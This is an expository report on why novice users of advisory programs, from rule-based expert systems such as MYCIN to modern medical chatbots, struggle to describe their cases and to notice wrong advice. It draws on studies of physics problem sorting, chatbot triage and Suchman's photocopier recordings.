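# Novice users of expert systems and their ability to detect wrong advice

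## What an expert system is and what it asks of its user

An expert system is a computer program that applies stored specialist knowledge, classically a collection of if-then rules, to a case that its user describes, usually by answering questions. It then returns advice of the kind a specialist would give. Gregor recounts in *Expert systems* that work on such programs began in the late 1960s, after general-purpose problem solvers had proved unsuitable for practical use. By the mid-1980s a Sydney hospital was using one every day to interpret thyroid tests, and the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) was using another, R1, to check and complete customers' orders. These systems owed much of their success to a narrow focus. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) took the word "expert" to imply narrow specialization as well as competence.

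Chatbots built on language models now give specialist advice to a far larger public. In this report, an advisory system is any program that people consult for such advice, including both expert systems and chatbots. People consult these systems for knowledge they lack, but in most designs they need some of that same knowledge to use the system well, because they have to describe the case correctly and notice when the advice is wrong.

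### The parts of the system

MYCIN, an expert system developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised physicians on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, written by MYCIN's developers, divides an expert system into two main parts, a knowledge base and an inference engine. A user interface connects these parts to the person using the system.

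The knowledge base holds what specialists know about the subject. In MYCIN it grew to about 500 rules. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* gives one of them in plain English, roughly as follows: if the organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard laboratory dye test) and rod-shaped, and it grows without oxygen, then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is a *Bacteroides*. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 for how strongly the evidence counts for or against a conclusion.

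The inference engine applies the rules to the case. MYCIN's engine used backward chaining, starting from a goal and working back to the facts. To identify an organism, it retrieved the rules with conclusions about the organism's identity and checked each rule's conditions. If a condition depended on a fact not yet recorded, finding that fact became a subgoal, and the engine looked for other rules that could supply it. If the rules failed to supply it, MYCIN prompted the user for it. If the user could not answer, the engine skipped the rule that needed the fact.

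The interface handled the conversation with the user. MYCIN printed whole English sentences but accepted only single words and standard phrases, so it did not have to understand free English (McCarthy, 1984, *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*). It corrected typing errors. Users could type a question mark to see a definition or sample answers, or WHY to see the rule behind a question.

MYCIN's rules linked symptoms to diseases, but Bobrow and colleagues note that it had no model of how a disease produces its symptoms or how a treatment cures the disease. When a user entered an answer that a doctor would find physiologically odd, the engine matched it against its rules like any other value.

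### A consultation with MYCIN

The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* records a session about a real 34-year-old Stanford patient, though his doctors did not use the program to choose his treatment. The user reported that a laboratory culture of the patient's cerebrospinal fluid (the liquid around the brain and spinal cord) was still in progress, and that a stained smear of the fluid showed no organisms. Question 14 asked about persistent headache and other neurological symptoms. Question 15 asked about signs a physician had observed, such as a stiff neck, coma or seizures. The user typed yes to both. MYCIN then printed a message that it would associate the culture with meningitis, and question 16 asked when evidence of the meningitis had first appeared.

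The dependence of one question on another is easiest to see at question 35: had the patient acquired the infection in hospital? Here the user typed WHY, and MYCIN displayed a rule with six conditions. Five of them already held:

- the infection was meningitis;
- the smear showed no organisms;
- the infection was bacterial;
- the patient had no history of neurosurgery;
- he was more than ten days old.

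The only condition left to check concerned the hospital. If it also held, the rule gave evidence for *E. coli* at 0.75, and for three other bacteria. The answer to question 32 had already settled the condition about neurosurgery. The system asked that question after the user answered yes to question 31, about surgery of any kind. If the user had also answered yes to question 32, the rule would have failed there, and the system would have had no reason under that rule to ask question 35. This consultation is adaptive, meaning that each question or instruction depends on the user's earlier answers or actions.

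After 43 questions, MYCIN recommended two antibiotics, ampicillin and gentamicin, to cover four bacteria that it had inferred from clinical evidence alone. The last answer was the patient's weight, 70 kilograms, which set the main gentamicin dose at 119 milligrams (1.7 milligrams per kilogram). The prompt also accepted pounds if the user typed the word. If a user entered the same weight as 154 and forgot the unit, the formula would give 262 milligrams.

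### Data gatherer and solution filter

Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, analyzed this design by describing a hypothetical computer consultant whose makers judged it by whether its solutions were usually correct. The user starts the session, and the machine then controls data gathering and offers a solution. The user may ask for a justification before accepting or overriding the solution. Designers typically left it to a person to collect facts and carry out decisions, so in Woods's analysis the person became an interface between the machine and its environment. That person's two jobs are to gather data and to filter out poor solutions.

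Woods left readers to judge how closely real systems fitted the description. Medical systems seem to have fitted it closely. In *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine*, Shortliffe (1991), who had developed MYCIN for his dissertation, agreed with two critics that many medical programs of the first decade followed a "Greek oracle" model, in which the physician answered the program's questions and otherwise deferred to it.

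Anyone could answer some of MYCIN's questions, such as the patient's age, but others required medical knowledge. MYCIN asked whether the patient had "ocular nerve dysfunction", whether he was a "compromised host" (a person with weakened defences against infection), and whether his history was consistent with epiglottitis. Answering that last question is a small diagnosis in itself, since the user must know what epiglottitis looks like even to say no. The help text could explain that scarring at the top of the lung on a chest X-ray counts as a risk factor for tuberculosis, but somebody still had to read the X-ray. MYCIN also let users attach a number from 1 to 10 to a doubtful answer, and choosing that number sensibly took knowledge too. A novice could honestly answer "unknown", but MYCIN then couldn't apply any rule that needed the missing fact.

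Woods asked in 1985 how much expertise a user needs to filter a machine's output, and answered that very little was known. He suggested two cues a user might rely on. The output may look odd for this type of problem, which a user can notice only with some idea of what normal output looks like. Or the user may remember that the machine tends to fail in this sort of situation, which requires past experience with it. A user could also solve the problem independently and compare answers, but someone who can do that hardly needs the consultation, except as a check.

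Filtering well means discrimination, the ability to accept right advice more often than wrong advice. A user who accepts everything or rejects everything has none. Woods feared that the design would push people towards these two habits. The user is responsible for the outcome but has authority only to accept or reject a finished solution. When a doctor refers a patient to a human specialist, by contrast, authority and responsibility generally pass to the specialist together.

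Woods objected to the whole arrangement because it treated the user as incompetent, an assumption he called "almost always unwarranted". He had in mind physicians and engineers, partial experts whose knowledge overlaps with the machine's. His objection is fair for them but applies much less to a novice, who may know the patient or the broken appliance better than anyone else and still not know which facts matter.

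### Who counts as a novice

A novice is a user without domain experience, meaning practice in the kind of problem the consultation is about. Skill with computers is irrelevant. A good programmer could have learned MYCIN's commands in an afternoon and still have been unable to examine a patient for neurological signs. Whether someone is a novice also depends on the problem. A specialist in infectious diseases could have done that examination, even with poor typing skills, but would be a novice at configuring one of DEC's computers.

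Familiarity with a particular system is different again. Regular users learn which phrases a program accepts and how to go back and change an answer. They may also learn where it tends to fail, which is Woods's second cue. But they can learn this only if they find out that it has failed, which is often hard without domain experience.

A novice may still do well to take an expert system's advice. McCarthy reports that MYCIN, used as intended, scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as experts in bacterial diseases. It was meant to be used by a physician, so these scores do not show how well it would have done with a layman's answers. Users who know the least have the most to gain from advice of that quality, but they are also the least able to notice when it is wrong.

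### Three kinds of error

Advice can be wrong because the case was described incorrectly, because the system's knowledge was faulty, or because the case lay outside the system's range. The first two causes both occurred with R1 at DEC. According to Bobrow and colleagues, a group at DEC monitored the problems that people reported and sorted them into five categories. One was an error in the input data. Three were faults in R1's knowledge: a wrong description of a component in the database, a wrong configuration rule, or a missing rule. In the fifth, the person reporting the problem was confused and nothing was wrong with R1.

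Even a careful user may give an expert system a wrong description of a case, because the program may have no way to record what the user observed. INTERNIST-1, a diagnostic program for internal medicine from the University of Pittsburgh, could not fully record the order in which symptoms appeared. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, gives the example of two patients with abdominal pain and fever. In the patient with appendicitis, the pain begins around the navel and moves to the lower right within hours, and fever follows. The patient with Crohn's disease has long-standing pain at the lower right and fever, and develops pain around the navel only later. Once a doctor had entered both cases, they differed only in whether the pain was "acute" or "chronic".

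Faulty knowledge is harder for a user to catch, because the user may answer every question correctly and still get wrong advice. DEC assigned a specific person to each category of genuine problem and revised the system for years. R1 grew from roughly 700 rules to more than 3,000, and somewhat less than 40 percent of the additions made major refinements to what it already covered. A novice at home lacks DEC's monitoring group and its technical editors, who had configured machines themselves.

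McCarthy gives an example of a case outside the system's range. If a user tells MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in his intestines, it recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before finishing the course. A physician would know that the diarrhoea needs treatment and would look elsewhere for how to treat it. Gregor lists this brittleness among the general disadvantages of expert systems. Performance drops sharply at the limits of the system's knowledge, and a novice may not know where those limits are.

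MYCIN could also fail in a safer way. It was finished before doctors understood Legionnaires' disease, so it had no entry for the bacterium that causes it. When a user typed in a bacterium that MYCIN had no entry for, it displayed "unrecognized response", which was unhelpful but which nobody could mistake for advice.

Missing knowledge is hard to separate from a case out of range, because the difference depends on what the developers meant the system to cover. The distinction is useful for working out what would catch the error. Users can find a wrong description of the case by going back over their answers, if they know what a right description would be. Detecting a faulty rule takes independent knowledge of the subject. Recognizing a case out of range requires knowing the system's limits, and McCarthy thought that MYCIN did reasonably well for a user who understood its limits and had common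 sense.

### Chatbots as advisers

A chatbot occupies the same place in a consultation as MYCIN did. The user describes a case, the program gives advice, and the user decides what to do with it, so both of Woods's jobs remain. The most visible change is that the user types free text instead of answering fixed questions. INTERNIST-1 had gone partway toward this. *Internist-I transcript* (Pople, 1982) reproduces a session that opens with a prompt to enter findings, and the user chooses which to enter. But those findings had to come from the program's list, which eventually held about 5,000. A chatbot accepts a description in the user's own words, such as "his neck hurts when he looks down". This helps a novice, as does being able to ask what a question means.

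When a MYCIN rule had a condition that was still unknown, the system asked the user about it, whether or not the user had thought it relevant. A chatbot can also ask follow-up questions, but it has no list of conditions to guarantee that it will. MYCIN's users had to understand the questions they were asked, while chatbot users more often have to guess what they should have been asked.

Language models also lack a fixed rule trace. They are neural networks, which Gregor described as black boxes because an observer usually cannot see what relationships they have learned. A chatbot will readily explain its advice, but the explanation is more text from the same model, so the user cannot treat it as a record of the steps that led to the answer. Language models are also harder to repair because they have no individual rule to find and rewrite, as DEC's staff could do when a rule spoiled a configuration.

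Chatbots also cover a wider range of subjects than the older systems. MYCIN covered a few kinds of infection, while a chatbot will discuss infections, tax returns and a faulty boiler in one sitting. It therefore lacks the narrow focus that made the older systems reliable. When it is unreliable on a subject, it may warn the user or decline to answer, but it may also write just as fluently as before, without a signal as plain as "unrecognized response".

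OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, has far more users than MYCIN, which never went into routine use. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

### The steps of a consultation

With either kind of program, a consultation makes these demands on the user, roughly in this order:

1. Describe the problem, which includes deciding what to mention.
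2. Answer questions or follow instructions that build on earlier answers. A mistake here can pass unnoticed, as the anthropologist Lucy Suchman found in the 1980s when she filmed people using a photocopier with a computerized help system.
3. Notice and correct any misunderstanding, a task in which a human expert would normally share.
4. Receive the advice, which may be wrong, and accept it, reject it or check it, perhaps after asking for an explanation or a second opinion.
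5. Act, and judge from the result whether the advice was any good.

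## How novices describe the problem and what they leave out

Anyone describing a problem leaves out most of what they could say. A person with a headache could mention when it began, where it hurts, what they ate, that they flew home on Sunday and that a sister gets migraines. Users therefore have to judge which facts matter before the system has given them any help. A doctor describing the same headache has possible causes in mind. She mentions that the pain came on suddenly because a sudden start makes some causes more likely. She also mentions absent symptoms, such as fever, which a novice has little reason to mention.

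### What novices see in a problem

The classic evidence for this difference comes from physics. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) compared eight advanced doctoral students with eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Each person grouped 24 textbook problems by how similarly they would solve them. They had no pencil and paper, so they had to sort the problems without working them out.

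The experts made 8.4 piles on average and the novices 8.6, and both groups sorted the cards in nearly the same way when they repeated the task, but they put different problems together. All eight novices paired two problems about rotating disks, and seven paired two about blocks on inclined planes. Six of the experts paired two problems that look little alike because conservation of energy solves both. Six also paired two that call for Newton's second law. The groups shared only five of 20 distinct categories. The experts were also slower at first, taking about 45 seconds per problem against the novices' 30, perhaps because finding the principle that solves a problem takes more work than recognizing the objects in it.

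In a second study, Chi and colleagues wrote 20 new problems in which the objects and the governing law varied separately. Two of the problems differed only in the question asked. A novice sorted the problems by their objects and wording. He labelled two problems "Conservation of Energy" because their wording was about energy, although the main principle in both was conservation of momentum. A physics professor's sorting differed from the researchers' analysis on only one problem.

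Another result suggests that novices can notice the important facts. Eight novices and eight experts, who were graduate students, circled the words that helped them judge how difficult each problem was. The experts circled fewer words, and the novices almost always circled those words too, along with others. The groups differed more in what they inferred from the words. When two physicists explained how they chose a method, they cited features such as "no external forces", which a problem might not state. Two novices with A grades in mechanics cited springs, friction and gravity.

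A novice who reports everything visible may therefore include the decisive fact, but probably won't if it has to be inferred. The physics students also had an easier task than the user of an advisory system, because somebody had already written the problem down for them.

These samples were small, and the second study rests largely on individual sorters. Mason and Singh, in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, later gave a similar task to three introductory classes, using some of the original problems, and reported results that contrasted with those of Chi and colleagues. The size of the difference between beginners in general and experts is therefore less certain than the 1981 result suggests.

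### Five ways a description fails

The most obvious failure is to omit a relevant fact. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) uses four physician-written scripts in which a patient opens with a vague message and reveals the serious facts later. One patient first reports vomiting and suggests food poisoning. He doesn't mention a "sugar problem" and a skipped shot until his third message. He has diabetes and has missed his insulin, so the vomiting may be a sign of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication. Nothing in the first message looks wrong or incomplete, so neither the patient nor the system has an obvious reason to revisit it.

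In another script the patient writes "leg sore maybe pulled it", marking the cause as a guess. Later messages mention swelling in one calf after a long ride and the use of birth control, which together suggest a possible blood clot. Hua and colleagues gave the script to three chatbot models, and all three included advice for a strained muscle in their first reply, before asking anything about clots. A rule-based system can also make it easier for a user's guess to be treated as fact, because someone who is guessing may still answer yes to a yes-or-no question. MYCIN let users enter a number to show how unsure they were, but they first had to realize that there was something to doubt.

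Users may also use the wrong word for what they have observed, or a word so loose that it could mean something else. The models interpreted "sugar problem" well enough. But when a 60-year-old with stomach pain wrote that he was going to "drink and sleep", which in the script meant alcohol, one model interpreted "drink" as water and recommended small sips.

Novices can also misunderstand an expert system's technical questions. Gaines's *Designing Expert Systems for Usability* lists among the problems of expert systems that they ask questions in specialist terms "with no assurance that these terms are understood as intended". Whitley's *Embedding expert systems in semi-formal domains* (1990) treats different interpretations of the same name as a basic limit on what a knowledge base can do. In medicine, for example, "acute" describes an illness that began recently or suddenly, while in everyday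 speech acute pain is severe pain. A patient who has had bad pain for six months could answer yes to "Is the pain acute?" in good faith, and the program would wrongly record the pain as recent.

Finally, the user may pose the wrong problem. Suppose the novice who mistook momentum problems for energy problems had consulted an advisory system. He would have asked how to apply conservation of energy, and a correct explanation of that principle would have left him with the wrong method. Checking each fact he supplied would not have revealed the mistake, because it was in his question.

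### The Oxford study

The largest test of how much these failures matter when people use chatbots is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford and elsewhere. They recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom between August and October 2024, and randomly assigned 340 to OpenAI's GPT-4o, 343 to Meta's Llama 3 and 314 to Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The remaining 301 formed a control group and could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of them used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, most often the National Health Service (NHS) site.

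Each participant received up to two of ten scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. The scenarios ranged from a common cold and hay fever to gallstones, pneumonia and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Three doctors wrote them and revised each one until they agreed on the right course of action. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering. Each scenario also included irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to pick out what mattered, as they would with a real illness.

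Participants chose the care the patient needed, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Naming one condition on the doctors' list counted as correct. The researchers also gave each complete scenario directly to the models 60 times.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Mentioned a relevant condition when talking to a participant | Chose the right care, given the full scenario |
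|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants using these models did much worse than the models did when given the full text. In each of these groups, fewer than 34.5 percent named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2 percent chose the right care. The control group chose the right care about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

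The table shows two drops in how often a relevant condition was identified. The rate was 18 to 32 percentage points lower in the conversations than with the full scenario, and it fell again in participants' final answers. The second drop was larger in all three groups, though for Llama 3 the two may have been nearly equal. Better descriptions alone would not have closed the gap, since many participants were shown a correct suggestion and did not use it.

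Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen conversations, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Users added symptoms later in seven of these, sometimes in response to the model's questions and sometimes unprompted. One user with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how severe it was or how often it came, details that could have pointed to gallstones. Several users mainly asked closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which narrowed what the model was likely to discuss.

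Two conversations about the haemorrhage show how much can depend on one detail. Both users told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but the model advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only one of them had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. Bean and colleagues present the conflicting advice as inconsistency by the model, which is fair, since either message should have raised alarm.

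The models also made mistakes. In two conversations they started with a correct answer and added wrong ones after the user gave more detail. In two others they focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One user with the kidney-stone scenario, however, steered Llama 3 away from a misreading and reached a correct conclusion.

The second loss comes partly from how participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 percent were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 percent were correct. This is only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random, so participants showed very little ability to tell correct suggestions from wrong ones.

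The size of the gap is uncertain. Counting one match as correct favours anyone who gives a long list, and the participants' lists were short. Nobody was ill, and a person in real pain might describe it more carefully, or might be too frightened to. Participants also worked from a written account of the symptoms, whereas a real patient has to notice them first. The comparison with the control group is probably more useful for somebody deciding whether to offer novices a chatbot, because it measures the chatbot against what people would otherwise do.

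Examination scores and simulated patients would not have revealed the problem. On some sets of medical examination questions, the models scored above 80 percent, while participants using them scored below 20 percent on the matching scenarios. When a language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases, far more often than people did, and its scores for each scenario barely predicted which conditions real users would identify.

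### Newer models

All three models in the Oxford study date from 2024 or earlier, and current models are much stronger. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical examinations but thought it unclear whether real users would benefit. The later studies described here are all medical, and none repeats the comparison between a model given the whole case and people using that model. They therefore don't show how far the gap has narrowed, but they give some idea of which parts of the problem remain.

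Recent models do well when the description is complete. In September 2025, *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared general-purpose chatbots with NHS 111 online, the health service's own symptom checker, on ten simulated cases. Across the three platforms, 27 of 30 recommendations matched the reference answer. ChatGPT asked a single follow-up question, and Google's Gemini asked none. The result provides little evidence about novices, because the test supplied complete case descriptions and no patient had to decide what to mention.

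The wording of a case can change the advice. Hua and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation of ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and colleagues, in which the system recommended care that was not urgent enough in more than half of the emergencies. When the description mentioned friends or family playing down the symptoms, recommendations in borderline cases shifted, mostly toward less urgent care. A novice who repeats such reassurance to a chatbot may think it is useful background.

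Hua and colleagues ran their own scripts in July 2026 on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, chosen to approximate the companies' public chatbots. The models gave home-care advice in 9 of 12 first replies, before the patient had answered any question. For the vomiting patient, none of the first replies included a question about chronic illness or regular medication. Once the patient disclosed the missed insulin, all three models identified the danger and urged prompt care.

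The three models were more careful when the patient's opening words sounded alarming. All three responded to "chest hurt" with emergency warnings and questions. A novice who doesn't know that a symptom is serious is less likely to describe it in alarming words, so this caution may be missing when the user needs it. Even so, the models usually gave cautious final recommendations, and they corrected the patient's unsafe plans in eight of nine cases.

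### Systems that ask for what is missing

Novices may not need to know what to mention, because the system can ask them, as doctors already ask patients. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study by Hampton and colleagues of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis made from the referral letter and the patient's history agreed with the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

Rule-based systems routinely ask users for information. In the 2025 comparison, NHS 111 online flagged three emergencies on its opening page and otherwise asked between 8 and 22 questions. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* tested another symptom checker on vignettes from real cases in which the original assessment of urgency had been wrong. The checker was right 91 percent of the time. Laypeople judging urgency were right 47 to 62 percent of the time in four earlier studies,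 but on different cases, so the figures are not directly comparable. Fixed questions prompt users for facts they might forget, if the designers thought to ask about them, but users can still misunderstand the wording, for example by taking "acute" to mean severe.

Chatbots may need to be told to ask questions first. Hua and colleagues tried a short instruction that named no diseases but told the models to put the most urgent questions before any advice. With it, none of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice too early, down from nine, and all contained at least three questions relevant to urgency. The order matters because a user may stop reading before reaching the questions. In a separate example from July 2026, ChatGPT asked the vomiting patient about major medical conditions only at the end of a long reply that began with advice about fluids and bland food.

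Asking more questions did not guarantee asking the right one. In a further test, a language model played the patient and revealed medical facts only when asked. The long car ride came out in all six conversations about the sore calf. In the vomiting case, the diabetes came out in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of the three with it, until the script disclosed the missed insulin. Perhaps leg pain suggests a clot readily enough to prompt a question about travel, while vomiting has so many causes that diabetes is easily overlooked. With one run per condition, this is only a demonstration, though a simulated patient that answers every question to the point is, if anything, easier to interview than a real one.

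In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) at Google trained a chatbot to seek context. They first interviewed 33 people as these people used prototypes to explore their own health questions. One prototype had to ask four to ten questions before answering. Participants valued being asked, even when the answer came several turns later. The final version used the main conversation only for clarifying questions and showed its best answer so far in a side panel. Another 130 people, none of them health professionals, tried both this chatbot and an ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash without knowing which was which. They rated the one that asked questions as more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to their situation.

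These ratings show that people will put up with questions, but not that the answers were right, which novices are poorly placed to judge. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Barr, 2026) had both clinicians and users assess a chatbot that collects a patient's history before a medical appointment. In the study, 802 American adults held 866 conversations, either with the structured chatbot or with a minimally instructed one built on the same model. The structured version was better at fitting its help to the patient's health context, reaching 98.9 percent on that measure. But the clinicians' and participants' assessments were not significantly correlated. A novice's satisfaction with the interview is therefore weak evidence that the system has asked for what it needs.

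## How an early wrong answer goes unnoticed

In an adaptive consultation, one mistake in answering a question or following an instruction can send all the later steps in the wrong direction. The mistake may do little harm if somebody notices it straight away. The most detailed account of how a person and a program can both miss it comes from a study of photocopying.

### The copier and its help system

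For *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985) filmed people using a large photocopier for the first time. She worked at a Xerox research centre, where the machine's support staff had passed on complaints that it was "too complicated", which puzzled its designers. Suchman first spent about 20 hours in offices watching new users with only written instructions for help. They were visibly confused, and so was she, which convinced her that she needed video.

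The version she filmed had an attached computer running what its designers called an expert help system. Users first described the job on a screen, including whether the original was bound. The program matched their answers to a procedure and displayed the instructions step by step. Fikes's *The Bluebonnet Expert Help System* lists the aims of what was probably the same program. That program asked whether the copies were on standard paper, so that users didn't have to choose between the top and bottom trays, and it never asked whether a bound original was two-sided. The designers had therefore already addressed some of the trouble novices have with technical questions.

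The program used sensors to track the user's progress. Each display of instructions ended with an action the sensors could detect, such as closing a cover, and that action brought up the next display. The program chose the next display by working back from the goal, much as MYCIN did. It began with the last step of the procedure and checked its conditions. When a condition did not hold, the program went back to the step that would satisfy it and displayed the instructions for that step.

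This worked well as long as the sensors registered what mattered. One pair of users found that their original was larger than standard paper and started again with the reduction feature on. The original was still on the glass, but the program skipped the instructions for placing it and went straight to the Start button only because the cover was closed. It had no record of the first attempt and couldn't detect whether there was anything on the glass.

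Suchman gave people tasks that she had seen cause trouble for new users, then left them to work without help. She encouraged them to work in pairs, because partners tell each other what they think is happening. She arranged the transcripts in four columns. The first held everything the users said and did that the machine could not detect, and the second held the few actions that it could. The third recorded what the machine did that users could perceive, and the fourth gave the designers' reason for that response. By comparing the columns, she could find the exact point where the users' interpretation diverged from the designers'.

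### Four copies of the first page

Two users wanted four copies of an unbound three-page document. The copier had an automatic feeder, and the instructions said to load all the originals at once. Older copiers took pages one at a time, and these users seem to have loaded the first page without reading the instruction. The table uses Suchman's columns.

| Users' actions the machine could not detect | Users' actions the machine could detect | What the users could perceive | Designers' reason |
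|---|---|---|---|
| They apparently do not read the instruction to load every page | They put one page in the feeder | An instruction to press Start | The originals are loaded |
| They look around the machine for the button, then find it on the screen | They select Start | Four copies, a message that the copies are made, and an instruction to remove the originals | The job is complete |
| One asks, "So it made four of the first?", looks at the screen and says "Okay" | None | No change | The originals are still in the feeder |
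| She holds the second page over the feeder | She takes out the first page | An instruction to remove the copies | The originals are out |
| She asks whether the screen says to put it in yet | She puts in the second page | An instruction to remove the originals | There is an original in the feeder |

The user thought she had already followed the last instruction because she had taken out the first page and put in the second. She was waiting for the machine to copy page two, but the program could not continue until the feeder was empty.

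This is a garden path, Suchman's term for a user's mistake that the system processes as a correct action, so that it goes undetected by both when it happens. The sensors could detect that the feeder had been loaded, but not whether it held one page or three. From then on, every response was correct for a one-page document. The user read each new instruction as confirmation of what she had just done. That is a sensible habit, because in conversation people expect a reply to bear on what they last said, and they carry on if nobody objects. The designers relied on the same expectation, but each new display seemed to confirm that she had correctly followed every instruction on the previous one, including those for actions that no sensor could detect.

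Anyone who knew the copier would have recognized the mistake from the user's question about the four copies, but the program had no access to her question. When she looked at the screen for an answer, she found a message so brief that it was true under both her understanding of the job and the designers'.

Suchman observes that by the time a user discovers this kind of trouble, its source is difficult or impossible to reconstruct. Here the first sign of trouble was a puzzling instruction to remove an original. A user looking for the cause would probably start with her last action, loading page two, which made sense if loading page one had been right.

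Suchman concedes that the program could have caught this mistake by checking whether the document had more than one page. She regards such a check as a substitute for hearing what the users say. Some misunderstandings are harder to test for than others, and a designer has to anticipate each one.

### The false alarm and the loop

Users also tried to repair actions that were correct, which Suchman calls a false alarm. One pair wanted five two-sided copies of a bound document. The copier could make these only from loose sheets, so the users first had to make a single unbound master copy, page by page on the glass. They copied the first page correctly and got one sheet, but one of them pointed out that they were supposed to have five copies. The screen showed the correct next step, which was to slide back the cover and remove the original, but this did not address their belief that the job had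 just failed. An overview at the start had explained the master copy, but this evidently had not helped them.

Later in the session the pair decided that the machine would produce the other four copies by itself, and they waited 11 seconds. When nothing happened, they guessed that they had to repeat the whole procedure five times. To go on to the next stage, they only had to lower part of the copier until it latched, an instruction one of them had just read aloud. Suchman suggests that users who believe a procedure is finished will mistake such a step for clearing up, like putting away the bowls after baking a cake.

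The loop began when users misidentified a part. One displayed instruction was to slide the "document cover" over the original. This cover was inside a larger assembly, the Bound Document Aid, which they had just opened. Pairs on at least three tapes closed the whole assembly instead, which returned the copier to its earlier state. The program then went back to the instruction for opening the assembly.

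The users at first thought this display was a new one. One woman noticed that her action hadn't matched the words, since she had not slid anything to the left but had "just banged it down". Her partner had already concluded that she must have done it properly because the display had changed.

Once users recognized the old instruction, they had to work out why it had come back. When people repeat an instruction, they usually mean that the listener should do the action again or that it went wrong the first time. The program, however, had returned to the first step whose conditions were not met, and Suchman could find no close equivalent in ordinary conversation. One pair decided that the copier was supposed to continue by itself. When it didn't, they supposed that the document was badly placed on the glass and that they had to reposition it, but the copier had no sensor to detect this. Another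 pair went back to the job description and selected "Help". They received help with that screen because the program could not detect that they were asking about the loop.

Pairs of users recovered by going through the steps again and reading them more literally. One user stopped at the word "slide", looked for something that slid, and found the cover. The copier made this easier because the right part was there to find and the machine went on to the next step when she closed it. A patient who misunderstands a question about symptoms may have no comparable way to check what the words mean.

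An answer can also be correct when the user gives it but become wrong later. One pair had told the program that their original was bound. They made the loose master copy, ran off their two-sided copies, and found the pages in the wrong order. When they tried again, they left the job description unchanged because they still thought of themselves as copying a bound document, so the program displayed the instructions for making another master. The pair waited, then opened and shut the assembly, hoping the machine would register the step as done. Eventually one of them realized that they had to change the answer about binding to no.

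Suchman wanted to study how misunderstandings develop, so she chose tasks known to be awkward, on one machine. The tapes are good evidence that these failures occur, and unusually good evidence of how they occur, but they cannot be used to estimate how often they happen to novices in general.

### From instructions to questions

The same thing can happen in a consultation made up of questions. Suppose the user in the MYCIN session had forgotten an operation and answered no to the question about surgery. The follow-up question about neurosurgery, which might have reminded the user of the operation, would not have appeared. MYCIN would presumably have accepted the answer without further checks, and the user would have moved on to the next question.

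MYCIN's users could catch an early wrong answer with the WHY command, which had no equivalent on the copier. At question 35, the command displayed a rule that included the condition about neurosurgery. But users had to think to ask, and to read the rule closely enough to spot the false condition.

Such mistakes accumulate faster when there are more questions and when each mistake is less likely to be caught. As an invented example, suppose a consultation has 12 questions and the user has a 5 percent chance of misreading each one, independently of the rest. The chance of answering all 12 without a misreading is 0.95¹², or about 54 percent, so nearly half of such consultations would contain at least one error.

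Now suppose that the user or the system catches 80 percent of misreadings at once. The chance of an uncorrected misreading falls to 1 percent per question (0.05 × 0.20), and 89 percent of 12-question consultations (0.99¹²) have no uncorrected misreading. In general, if *p* is the chance of a misreading, *c* the chance of catching it and *n* the number of questions, the share of consultations with no uncorrected misreading is (1 − *p*(1 − *c*))ⁿ. Clearer questions that cut misreadings from 5 percent to 1 percent would have the same effect as catching 80 percent of them.

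Longer consultations are more likely to include a misreading. The MYCIN session had 43 questions, and with the same invented rates, only 11 percent of sessions that long would have no misreadings. Catching 80 percent of misreadings would raise the share of sessions with no uncaught misreadings to 65 percent.

The calculation's least realistic assumption is that misreadings are independent. A user who thinks that "acute" means severe will misread every question that contains the word. When misreadings cluster like this, more consultations are free of them than calculated, but the others tend to contain several. In the extreme case, 5 percent of users misread every question and the others misread none, so 95 percent of consultations contain no misreadings. Not every misreading changes the advice, either. The catch rate will also vary considerably between mistakes, and for a garden path it is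 close to zero when it matters.

### Technicians with an expert system

Suchman's users were new to the copier, so a little knowledge of the machine might have prevented some of their trouble. Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, studied technicians troubleshooting with an expert system and distinguished those who took an active part from those who were passive.

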